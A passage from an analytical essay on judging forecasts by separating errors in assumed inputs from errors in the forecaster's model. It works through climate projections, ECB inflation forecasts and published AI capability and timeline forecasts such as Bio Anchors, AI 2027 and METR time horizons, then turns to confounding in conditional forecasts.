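James Hansen's projections are the best known because they featured in testimony to the US Congress. He called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of his three, and it overestimated the warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mostly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (which include ozone-damaging refrigerants) than there turned out to be.

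The two percentages are enough for a rough split. If the observed warming is set at 100, Scenario B projected 154. Dividing by 1.27 gives 121, which is what a proportional model would have projected with the right forcing. Of the overshoot of 54, 33 is therefore scenario error and 21 is response error. If the response error is removed first, the split is 27 and 27, so whether forcing was the main cause depends partly on the order chosen. The corrected skill score of 0.79 agrees with a remaining error of 21%, and the observations are uncertain enough that Hausfather and colleagues call the result consistent with them. Part of the 21% also arises because the model figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which makes the models' trends look about 7% too high.

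Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised such evaluations, proposed a simpler test in a comment on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future*, a post by Hausfather's co-author Gavin Schmidt (2019). The test is to find the scenario that came closest to reality and check its temperature. Pielke is right that Hansen's forecast predicted too much warming by that test. But even the closest scenario, Scenario B, had the wrong forcing, and that error accounts for more than half of the overshoot if the forcing is corrected first.

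Putting the realized inputs into the model makes the two 1970 projections look worse. Both had the warming nearly right because two errors roughly cancelled, as Chloe's did. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the response too strong. They also counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The climate researcher Nic Lewis notes that total forcing has grown over 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. An early model that matched both the observed warming and the observed carbon dioxide must therefore have overstated the response by more than 50%.

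Rasool and Schneider's projection did badly on both measures because their model's response was far too weak. Schneider explained the error in 1975, and the model he published with Thompson in 1981 has a corrected skill score of 0.82. A modeller who blamed the miss on emissions would have had no reason to look for the faulty physics.

The correction didn't improve the average skill score, which is 0.69 on both measures. Of the 17 scores, eight rose, eight fell and one stayed the same. The increase from 10 consistent projections to 14 may partly reflect a more lenient test, since uncertainty about the forcing widens the confidence intervals. Manabe's projection counts as consistent after the correction, but the range for its skill score is −0.11 to 0.94.

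### Where the climate correction fails

Scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions, with forcing roughly constant after 2000. Its skill score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 when Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing. The oceans take time to warm, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing stops increasing. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing gives an implausibly strong response.

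The opposite happens when forcing rises very fast. Scenario A's forcing grew 97% faster than the real forcing, and its skill score of 0.38 suggests it overshot the warming by about 62%. Dividing 1.62 by 1.97 gives 0.82, so by this measure the model's response was 18% too weak, even though the same model's response looked 21% too strong in Scenario B. The straight line is therefore only an approximation, and it works best when the assumed and realized drivers are close. In most of the projections, forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the observed rate.

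Short periods also make it hard to judge a model. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data couldn't distinguish a good model from a bad one, and even the 2001 projection's corrected skill score could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. The realized forcing is itself uncertain, mainly because the effect of aerosols is hard to measure, so the researchers combined 1,000 possible forcing histories with five temperature records and repeated the comparison for all 5,000 combinations.

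McKitrick, an economist writing on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, doesn't think the exercise is informative about climate models at all. One of his objections is that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world in the early 1990s, near the start of the period used for judging Hansen, and so made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade. He puts Scenario B's trend at 0.28°C a decade, or 0.22°C after division by 1.27, which is 10% above the raw trend but 47% above the adjusted one. However, his own test found no significant difference between the two observed trends.

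McKitrick's other objection is statistical. Regressing temperature on forcing from human activity can produce a slope that looks much more precise than it is, because the forcing is nonstationary (it wanders instead of returning to a fixed trend), while temperature does return to one in his tests. He used year-to-year changes instead. He again found no significant difference between models and observations, but the confidence intervals for the observed response now included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concludes that the records are too short to estimate the response.

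McKitrick concedes that using yearly changes throws away much of the information in the data, including any delayed effect of forcing on temperature. Hausfather and colleagues also had physical grounds for their straight line, so they weren't relying only on two series that happened to rise together. McKitrick's objection therefore undermines the stated precision of the 14 consistent results more than the idea of correcting for forcing. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in its sixth assessment report, repeats both comparisons for some of the projections.

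### Inflation forecasts at the European Central Bank

Economists routinely use input substitution. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks forecast inflation using stated assumptions about energy prices, exchange rates, interest rates and foreign demand. They take the energy prices directly from futures markets.

In the first quarter of 2022, inflation was 2.0 percentage points above the forecast from the previous December, the largest one-quarter-ahead error since the forecasts began in 1998. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, multiplied the error in each assumption by that assumption's effect on inflation in the staff's models. Wrong assumptions, mainly about energy, accounted for 1.6 of the 2.0 points, and for about three quarters of recent errors on average.

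Less than a year later, the share of the error that the assumptions couldn't explain had reached 50% for the third quarter of 2022 and almost 100% for the fourth, according to *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023). Companies were probably passing on higher costs faster than the models allowed, and the economy was recovering from the pandemic more strongly than staff had expected.

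But a different forecast of the same fourth quarter has nearly the opposite split. Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, reran one of the ECB's main models from December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, using the energy prices, food prices and other inputs that followed. Staff had missed inflation at the end of 2022 by nearly 8 points. Energy and food prices explained about 70% of the model's error. The forecast behind the 2023 figure dated from September 2022, when staff already knew that energy was expensive, so its scenario error was much smaller. Each split describes one forecast made on one date, so evaluators shouldn't quote it as a fact about the year being forecast.

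The 70% is probably also too generous to the model. The inputs that Angelini and colleagues replaced include consumer prices for energy and food, which are components of the inflation rate. When Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, assumed perfect knowledge only of oil and gas prices on commodity markets, the models still forecast far too little consumer energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. Predicting what households will pay when wholesale gas prices rise is part of the model's response, so feeding in the prices households actually paid shifts errors in that prediction to the scenario side. Evaluators of AI forecasts would shift errors in the same way if they inferred algorithmic efficiency from benchmark results and then treated it as an input.

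The re-run also leaves out any judgement that staff added to the model's output. If a published forecast p differs from f(x_assumed), the identity needs a third term, f(x_assumed) − p. Suppose Ines had raised her model's output from 3 doublings to 4 because she expected AI systems to speed up research. Her miss would be 3 doublings, made up of 3 for compute, 1 for the response and −1 for her adjustment. If she would have made the same adjustment regardless of compute, it belongs in her response function, and her response error is zero. Only she can say whether she would have, and she has to state this beforehand.

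Over a longer period, the correction helps most with distant forecasts. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, worked out what staff would have forecast from 2012 to early 2024 if they had known the path of most of their assumptions. The root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, fell to 86% of its original size for the current quarter and to 60% for two years ahead. The full effect is presumably larger, because the analysis left out gas prices. It used the models' multipliers as estimated at the time of each forecast, which keeps later learning out of the forecaster's response function. The other 2024 analysis used multipliers from late 2023, after staff had added a separate channel for gas prices, so it tests the ECB's current model and can't show what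 staff believed in 2021.

To explain the remaining error, Angelini and colleagues changed the model itself by strengthening the effect of energy prices on other prices. This reduced the average error for inflation excluding energy and food by about 60%. The diagnosis is useful, and staff are now recalibrating their models along these lines. But the smaller error isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because the researchers chose the change after seeing the outcome.

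Some of the response may really have changed. Before the pandemic, growth above forecast didn't bring inflation above forecast, but since 2023 both have tended to come in below forecast. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026), in *Learning from misses*, think inflation may have become more sensitive to slack in the economy, or that higher interest rates worked better than expected. If so, a model that correctly captured the earlier relationship would no longer be accurate.

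The ECB now reviews its forecast errors every June. According to its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026), unexpected energy prices accounted for about 60% of the errors in short-term inflation forecasts in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026, though energy makes up less than 10% of what households buy.

### What carries over to AI

The identity works for any model that someone can rerun, including a response curve read off a survey. Evaluators of AI forecasts can also treat uncertain inputs as Hausfather does. For instance, if they know only that compute doubled between 3.5 and 4.5 times, Ines's response error is between 0.25 and 1.75 doublings.

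Climate scientists have a great advantage, however, because they know from physics that warming should be nearly proportional to forcing, and that relationship was the same in 2017 as in 1970. AI has no equivalent law. The closest is Whitfill and his co-authors' equation for time horizons, which they checked on only two families of models. Developers can also change how compute affects capabilities, as they did when they moved spending from pretraining to post-training. Much like the ECB's staff in 2021, AI forecasters therefore have a model fitted to recent history and no guarantee that the relationship will last. A response error in AI may mean that the forecaster misread the evidence, or that the evidence was sound but the relationship later changed.

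Climate scientists can also convert methane, carbon dioxide and halocarbons into a common unit, watts per square metre, using the gases' properties without looking at the temperature record. AI researchers can't measure effective compute independently of capabilities in this way.

Something like Scenario C could plausibly happen in AI. If a power shortage or a new law stopped compute from growing, capabilities would probably keep improving for a while as developers made better use of the compute they had. Dividing that improvement by a tiny change in compute would make compute look far more effective than it is. A response function that takes the whole path of compute over time and allows for delayed effects would handle this better than a single slope.

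McKitrick's statistical worry also applies more strongly to AI. Compute and benchmark scores have both risen almost every year, so a regression of scores on compute over six or seven annual observations would fit about as well with the calendar year in place of compute. Evaluators should therefore not estimate an "actual" slope for AI and grade forecasters by their distance from it, although Hausfather and colleagues could do this for climate. The driver-first split works without such a slope, but it requires the version of the forecaster's model that produced the forecast. The next section covers how many published AI forecasts meet that condition.

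## Re-score published AI forecasts on realized inputs

Few published AI forecasts come with a model that other people can rerun. The most influential exception is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate was 2050.

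### Bio Anchors

Cotra first estimated how much compute TAI would take with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology that Epoch AI summarises in a visual guide. The smallest estimate, the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, was about 10^28 FLOP. The largest, all the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved, was about 10^41. She put 65% of the weight on three estimates in between, for a neural network with about the processing power of a brain. These centre on 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, depending on how much experience the network needs to tell whether a change has helped.

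She then asked when a developer could afford that much. The answer depends on the money spent on the largest training run, the compute each dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency. She assumed that from 2025 spending would double every two years, compute per dollar every 2.5 years, and efficiency every two to three years.

The forecast now seems late compared with most current ones, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes this mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which grew about 3.0× a year when Cotra had expected about 1.3×. He took the realized figures from John Crox, who in 2025 had compared a successor to Bio Anchors with Epoch AI's data.

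One of the essay's numbers must be wrong. It gives 3.6× a year both as the actual growth in physical compute and as the growth in effective compute that Cotra had expected. Her assumptions multiply to 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.5×, and Crox also gives about 2.5× for the successor model. If Cotra had expected 3.6×, efficiency would explain 77% of the gap between expected and actual growth, but with 2.5× it explains about 56%. Both shares are measured in logarithms so that the factors' contributions can be added.

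Epoch AI's newer figures, given earlier, reduce that share further. With training compute growing 5× a year, they leave 2.4× for spending on the chips themselves:

| Factor | Cotra's assumed yearly growth | Realized yearly growth | Logarithmic gap | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips for the run | 1.41× | 2.4× | 0.53 | 29% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.32× | 1.49× | 0.12 | 7% |
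| Run length | 1× | 1.4× | 0.34 | 19% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.32× | 3.0× | 0.82 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 15× | 1.81 | 100% |

Cotra forecast the cost of the whole run, and a longer run costs more, so her spending figure already covers run length. Alexander says that she ignored it. The two rows should be combined, and together they account for 48% of the gap.

The table is still unfair to her because it compares her assumptions for 2025 onwards with growth that mostly happened earlier. She expected compute to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her 2020 model assumed the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

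Cotra was almost exactly right about physical compute in 2025, though perhaps by luck. In 2022 she raised her estimate of compute per dollar almost tenfold, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. At her revised estimate, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $130 million. Her original forecast probably overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and the two errors cancelled.

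Cotra's error on efficiency was much larger. Five years at her rate gives a gain of about 4×, while five years at 3.0× a year gives 243×. Efficiency therefore accounts for 95% of the gap in effective compute by 2025, and would account for 93% even if it grew only 2.5× a year. Alexander's diagnosis is right for 2025, although his figures don't establish it. If evaluators count efficiency as part of the response, as recommended earlier, Cotra had hardly any scenario error by 2025.

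Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.68× a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which they can't do for TAI. This adjustment explains about 30% of her error in the yearly rate, and the study's own slow rate explains the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on efficiency than on any other part of the model.

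### Compute requirements that nobody has tested

The same numbers allow a rough rerun of the forecast. Keep Cotra's three main compute requirements, start in mid-2025, and compare her assumptions with the realized level and growth of effective compute:

| Compute needed with 2020 algorithms | Date on Cotra's assumptions | Date if realized growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 FLOP | 2037 | 2028 |
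| 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2044 | 2030 |
| 10^37 FLOP | 2050 | 2032 |

The last date is probably too early, because Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, and at the current growth rate developers would reach that cap around 2030. The compute requirements still differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates when they are met are now four years apart instead of 13. When the drivers grow this fast, even a very large error in the estimate of the compute TAI needs moves the date by only a few years.

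None of this shows that the requirements are right, because only the lowest has been tested so far. Grok 4's compute, multiplied by five years of efficiency gains, comes to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is ten times the central value of the estimate based on a human lifetime, and TAI hasn't arrived. But Cotra gave that estimate a weight of only 5%, and under her model TAI had only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If it doesn't arrive by then, her log penalty will be 0.08, compared with 0.01 for someone who gave it a 1% chance. Her estimates for the larger requirements can't be tested until TAI arrives or effective compute passes them without it.

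The model can also take other people's forecasts of its drivers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters forecast quantities close to Cotra's inputs. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar reports that these inputs moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090.

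However, the drivers explain only a small part of the disagreement. The model gives a 78% chance that the compute for TAI will be affordable by 2100 with Cotra's inputs, and 60% with the superforecasters' inputs. But the superforecasters themselves gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by then, their definition of TAI. Of the 75-point difference, 18 points come from the drivers and 57 from everything else, including the difference between being able to afford the compute for TAI and having TAI.

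The superforecasters also underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate for completed runs was already higher. Correcting this would remove some of the 18 points, but it wouldn't show whether the superforecasters were right to doubt the rest of the model.

### Why Davidson's date moved to 2030

Crox checked the successor, Tom Davidson's 2023 model. It estimates its compute requirement with the same method as Bio Anchors, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and adds the effect of AI systems that help with AI research. In the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. His model simulates how quickly developers would cross that gap.

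Crox made two changes to the inputs of Davidson's model. He first raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5× to about 12× a year, which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together the two changes gave late 2028. Astral Codex Ten says that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but 2030 is his average across scenarios with different assumptions, some of them with slower growth in compute and efficiency.

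The second change on its own gave 2032, so the effect of each change depends on the order:

| Order | Years due to driver growth | Years due to the compute requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver growth first | 5 | 6 |
| Compute requirement first | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 7 |

Only the first change is input substitution. In the second, Crox re-estimated the response function from what AI systems could already do. That is a reasonable way to make a new forecast, but it can't count in favour of the 2023 model, which had the requirement wrong if Crox is right. The 2.5% is also a guess, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. His conservative and aggressive scenarios, which also vary the growth rates, end in 2035 and 2026.

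### Whether the inputs were the problem at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that Cotra's whole method was unsound, partly because some new paradigm would make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026. One critic of the essay disagrees, arguing that progress sped up because developers learned to use more compute when a model answers a question. GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, well short of the usual hundredfold step.

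Alexander calls this a "kink" and thinks it is too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude that Cotra's model covers. Another participant in the discussion partly defends her, arguing that the new technique gave about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

Evaluators can't settle the dispute from the numbers alone, because Cotra's model has no input for compute used at answering time. They must count the gain as either algorithmic efficiency or response error. Those who choose efficiency will conclude that the model was sound and one input was wrong, while those who choose response error will conclude that a driver was missing. The efficiency estimates given earlier provide some evidence for the critic. If better methods only multiplied compute, they should help about equally on all tasks, but the measured gains are much larger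 for mathematics and coding than for predicting text.

The critic also objects to multiplying guesses together. Rough estimates often work because some of the errors cancel. If five independent factors are each off by about 2×, their product is typically off by a little under 5×. A compute requirement somewhere between 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP is a far worse guess than that, and averaging the possibilities helps only if one of them is close to the truth. Putting in realized drivers can't answer this objection because it leaves the compute requirement unchanged.

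### "Situational Awareness" after one year

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year. He expected about the same again from "unhobbling", his word for training and tools that bring out abilities a model already has.

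A year later, a reader checked the forecast against public data up to June 2025. The check treats these three quantities as drivers and groups five others, such as investment and revenue, as indicators. The results were mixed:

| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a leading model in May | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 (speculative) |
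| Largest training cluster in June | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Worldwide AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four firms, not all for AI |
| Leading company's AI revenue early in the year | $10 billion annualised | $13 billion at Microsoft |

Grok 3 was about 2.5 times above the line for training compute, so the result depends heavily on which model the evaluator picks. Revenue was forecast to reach $20–40 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project, which is at the bottom of that range.

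The check overstates the yearly gain in efficiency because it counts 15 months since GPT-4's release in March 2023, when 27 had passed. It multiplies the published savings from better optimisers, sparser models and better data to get a total gain since GPT-4 of about 3.6× on cautious figures and 10.8× on optimistic ones. Over 15 months, that is 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which matches the forecast. Over 27 months, however, Aschenbrenner's rate gives 13×, more than even the optimistic figure. A commenter also doubted the savings claimed for new optimisers, and without them the range falls to 2.4–5.4×. Developers may have made larger gains that they never published, so the shortfall is uncertain, but the evidence in the check doesn't support its verdict that efficiency was on track.

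Unhobbling is even harder to grade. The check's estimate of 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year is based partly on how much the new techniques raised benchmark scores, so it is circular in the way already described for algorithmic efficiency.

Most of the indicators are also upstream drivers, so the check provides almost no evidence about whether this much compute produces an AI researcher, a question outside its stated scope. Its overall conclusion that the timeline is plausible depends on the answer. If the drivers stay near Aschenbrenner's trend lines and no such system exists by the end of 2027, his miss will be response error.

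### AI 2027's compute and capability predictions

The scenario AI 2027 made dated predictions about capabilities and inputs. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 by the pace of actual progress relative to the forecast, where 1× means on schedule and 0.5× means half as fast. It estimated the overall pace at about 0.65×.

That figure averages over categories. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule, and the mean rises to 0.75× if every prediction counts equally. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1×, the other eight averaged about 0.53×. The compute forecast therefore did much better than the predictions about what would follow from it.

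Not all of the other eight are about capabilities. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, whereas the scenario predicted that companies would reach that level in June. The clearest capability miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

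Compute was on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. AI Futures Project's best guess, though it is very unsure, is that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If benchmark scores depend on a company's total compute, nearly all of the miss is response error, but if they depend on the largest run, some of it is scenario error. AI 2027 would have needed to state which of these two measures its benchmark forecasts were based on.

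Two of the grades also depend on what counts as the original forecast. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04× the pace of a central trajectory from the timelines model behind AI 2027. But the graph that readers saw contained an error, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66× the pace of the line on that graph. Evaluators should use the model to test what the forecasters believed and the graph to grade what the public was told. The speedup that AI gives to AI research is behind schedule mainly because AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of what the speedup was in early 2025. The forecast therefore started too high, but this is little evidence of whether it predicted the later growth correctly.

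AI Futures Project has also, in effect, made a new conditional forecast. In AI 2027, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027. At 65% of the original pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the slower growth in training compute and staff that AI Futures Project expects, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Evaluators can later use whichever version is closer to the realized inputs. AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns the capabilities that a given amount of compute will bring, so the part of the comparison that tests those capabilities matters more.

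### Benchmark forecasts from compute and from dates

David Owen tested a response function in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted benchmark scores to training compute and checked how well the fitted curves predicted the scores of models trained with more compute. Because he used those models' actual compute, every miss was response error. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the average miss was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Ben's 10-point response error in the benchmark contest could therefore easily come from the quirks of one benchmark.

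In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents whose tools and prompts had received little work would solve 54%.

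According to AI Futures Project, the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, so the first forecast was 6 points too high. The group survey it reviews was 7 points too high on the same benchmark. The 54% forecast can't be graded against the 81% score because it needs a result from a deliberately simple agent.

Nobody can re-score the 87% forecast on realized compute, because the formula behind it takes only the date as input. The assumed date can't turn out to be wrong, so scenario error is zero and the whole 6-point miss counts as response error. If training runs did stop growing after GPT-4.5, that could explain why the forecast was too high, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much lower the score should then have been.

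Evaluators could put the Elo rating that models actually reached into the forecast. This would show whether Pimpale and colleagues misjudged general progress or only its effect on this benchmark. Both parts of the error would still be response error, because the rating is itself a measure of capability. Refitting the curve with compute in place of dates would be less useful, because it would produce a new forecast and require compute figures that developers of closed models mostly don't publish.

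### Time horizons that follow compute

Whitfill and his co-authors' equation does have compute as its input. They derive it from two assumptions, which in a simple form look like this. The first is that the time horizon H rises as a power of effective compute, written here as efficiency A times physical training compute C:

H = k × (A × C)^α, so growth of H = α × (growth of A + growth of C).

The second is that better algorithms come from experiments, and get harder to find as efficiency improves. If E is the compute used for experiments,

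growth of A = b × E^λ / A^β.

For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. That requires growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E. If experiments and training also use compute that grows at the same rate, then

growth of H = α × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

and everything before the last term is the constant c. There is no need to estimate α, λ and β separately, because past growth gives c. With the doubling times given earlier, 5.2 months for training compute and seven for the time horizon, c is roughly 5.2/7 = 0.74. If compute growth fell from 5× to 3.6× a year, as it might when run length stops rising, the horizon would double about every 8.7 months.

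The simple form leaves out the role of AI systems that do research themselves, and its assumption of proportional growth holds only once growth has settled. If compute growth suddenly slowed, efficiency would at first keep growing at nearly its old rate, because that rate depends on the large stock of experimental compute that developers already have. The equation would therefore predict too sharp a slowdown for the first few years.

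Under OpenAI's compute projections, agents would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability about seven years later than the simple trend implies, compared with a four-year delay at 50% reliability.

Data from 2026 are already evidence against a constant c. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) finds that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about 46× a year for c to stay at 0.74. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, only about a third of one doubling. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, compute would have had to grow 16× a year, and no estimate of compute growth is close to that.

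Suppose a forecaster had used the equation at the start of 2024 and correctly expected compute to grow 5× a year. Over two years, the equation gives 3.4 doublings of the time horizon, while METR's rate gives 8.2. The scenario error is zero because the compute forecast was correct, so the whole gap of 4.8 doublings is response error. The most likely reason for the gap is that developers began to use much more compute in post-training and in answering each question, a change that total training compute doesn't capture. Astral Codex Ten dates the change in the trend to the same period and links it to the same technique.

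This doesn't test the equation's prediction about a slowdown. Capabilities could have sped up for other reasons and still depend heavily on compute. Slower compute growth would then delay them from a higher starting point. In OpenAI's projections, the slowdown doesn't start until about 2028. METR will need longer tasks by then, because it already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

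## Check whether driver and outcome share a cause

Investment pays for compute, which improves models, but better models also bring in revenue and attract investors. If you learn that AI investment was high in 2028, you learn that developers had more to spend and that earlier models were probably good enough to make people want to fund the next ones. A good conditional forecast uses both facts, but a government deciding whether to add its own money needs to know only the effect of that money.

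Statisticians write P(Y given H) for the chance of Y if you observe that H happened, and P(Y given do(H)) for the chance of Y if someone makes H happen. The blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and they smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin might reduce the risk a little.

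### Early progress that brings in money

Take the best score on the coding benchmark at the end of 2028. Suppose there is an even chance that developers make a breakthrough in 2027, which would add 20 points. If they do, there is an 80% chance that companies set big budgets for 2028, and if they don't, a 20% chance. Big budgets add 4 points either way. The expected scores are below, with the chance of each case in brackets:

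| | Ordinary budgets | Big budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 50% (40% chance) | 54% (10% chance) |
| Breakthrough | 70% (10% chance) | 74% (40% chance) |

Someone who sees big budgets should put the chance of a breakthrough at 40/50, or 80%. Someone who sees ordinary budgets should put it at 20%. The accurate conditional forecasts are therefore

big budgets: 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 54 = 70%,

ordinary budgets: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54%.

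The forecasts conditional on big and ordinary budgets differ by 16 points, but the budgets themselves add 4. If a government set budgets regardless of what happened in 2027, the chance of a breakthrough would stay at 50% whichever budget it chose, and the forecasts would be 64% with big budgets and 60% with ordinary ones.

In general, write g for the state of the shared cause, here whether there was a breakthrough, and E for an expected value. Then

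E(Y given H) = Σ E(Y given H and g) × P(g given H),

E(Y given do(H)) = Σ E(Y given H and g) × P(g).

Only the weights differ. The two are equal if H carries no news about g, or if g doesn't affect the outcome.

In reality the loop runs repeatedly. Spending in 2026 improves the models of 2027, whose revenue helps to pay for 2028, so a forecast conditional on spending in 2028 also picks up the effect of spending in 2026. Revenue is the most exposed of the drivers discussed earlier, since customers pay for models that already work. (Economists' growth forecasts given rapid AI progress have a similar ambiguity, because a booming economy would also pay for more AI research.)

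A shared cause can also make a driver's effect look smaller than it is. The reasoning techniques that let OpenAI make GPT-5 with a smaller training run than GPT-4.5's also made it a better model, so anyone who compared the two would underestimate the effect of compute.

### Regulation after fast progress or an accident

When the driver is regulation, a shared cause can even reverse the sign of its apparent effect on the outcome. Suppose fast progress has a 30% chance of happening and would take the best score to 80%, while slower progress would take it to 55%. Legislators have a 60% chance of passing a strict limit on training runs after fast progress and a 10% chance otherwise. The limit lowers the score by 5 points in both cases.

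The overall chance of a limit is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%, and 18 of those 25 percentage points come from cases of fast progress. The conditional forecasts are

limit: 0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 50 = 68%,

no limit: 0.16 × 80 + 0.84 × 55 = 59%.

A politician who read these forecasts as causal would conclude that limiting training runs speeds up AI. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes the same mistake with a climate treaty. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a treaty, emissions will be higher in the futures that have one, even if the treaty does nothing.

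An accident that leads to a limit could bias the comparison in either direction. A serious accident is perhaps more likely when systems are very capable, which would again make capabilities look high given a limit. But developers might also slow down voluntarily after an accident, and the comparison would then count the effect of that slowdown as an effect of the limit.

A decision is also evidence about whoever makes it. In 2022 a play-money prediction market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and its implied figure without one was 5.4%. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because planes would clash and the war would escalate, but notes that leaders willing to declare the zone might also take other risks. Similarly, a government willing to limit training runs might also restrict chip sales.

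The forecast can mislead even if the law affects the outcome and the two share no other cause. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh, 2024) describes a hypothetical law that raises the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and passes the law only if the answer is 10%. The correct forecast if the law passes is therefore 10%, but passing it without the study would raise the chance to only 9% on average. Similarly, if legislators drop the limits that their advisers expect to do little, the limits that pass will have unusually large effects.

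### Mask mandates, and questions that never resolve

Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference for Social Mobility and COVID-19* that forecasters during the pandemic mostly worked on prediction, such as how many cases a county would have next week, whereas policymakers also needed to know about causation, such as what would happen if everyone wore masks.

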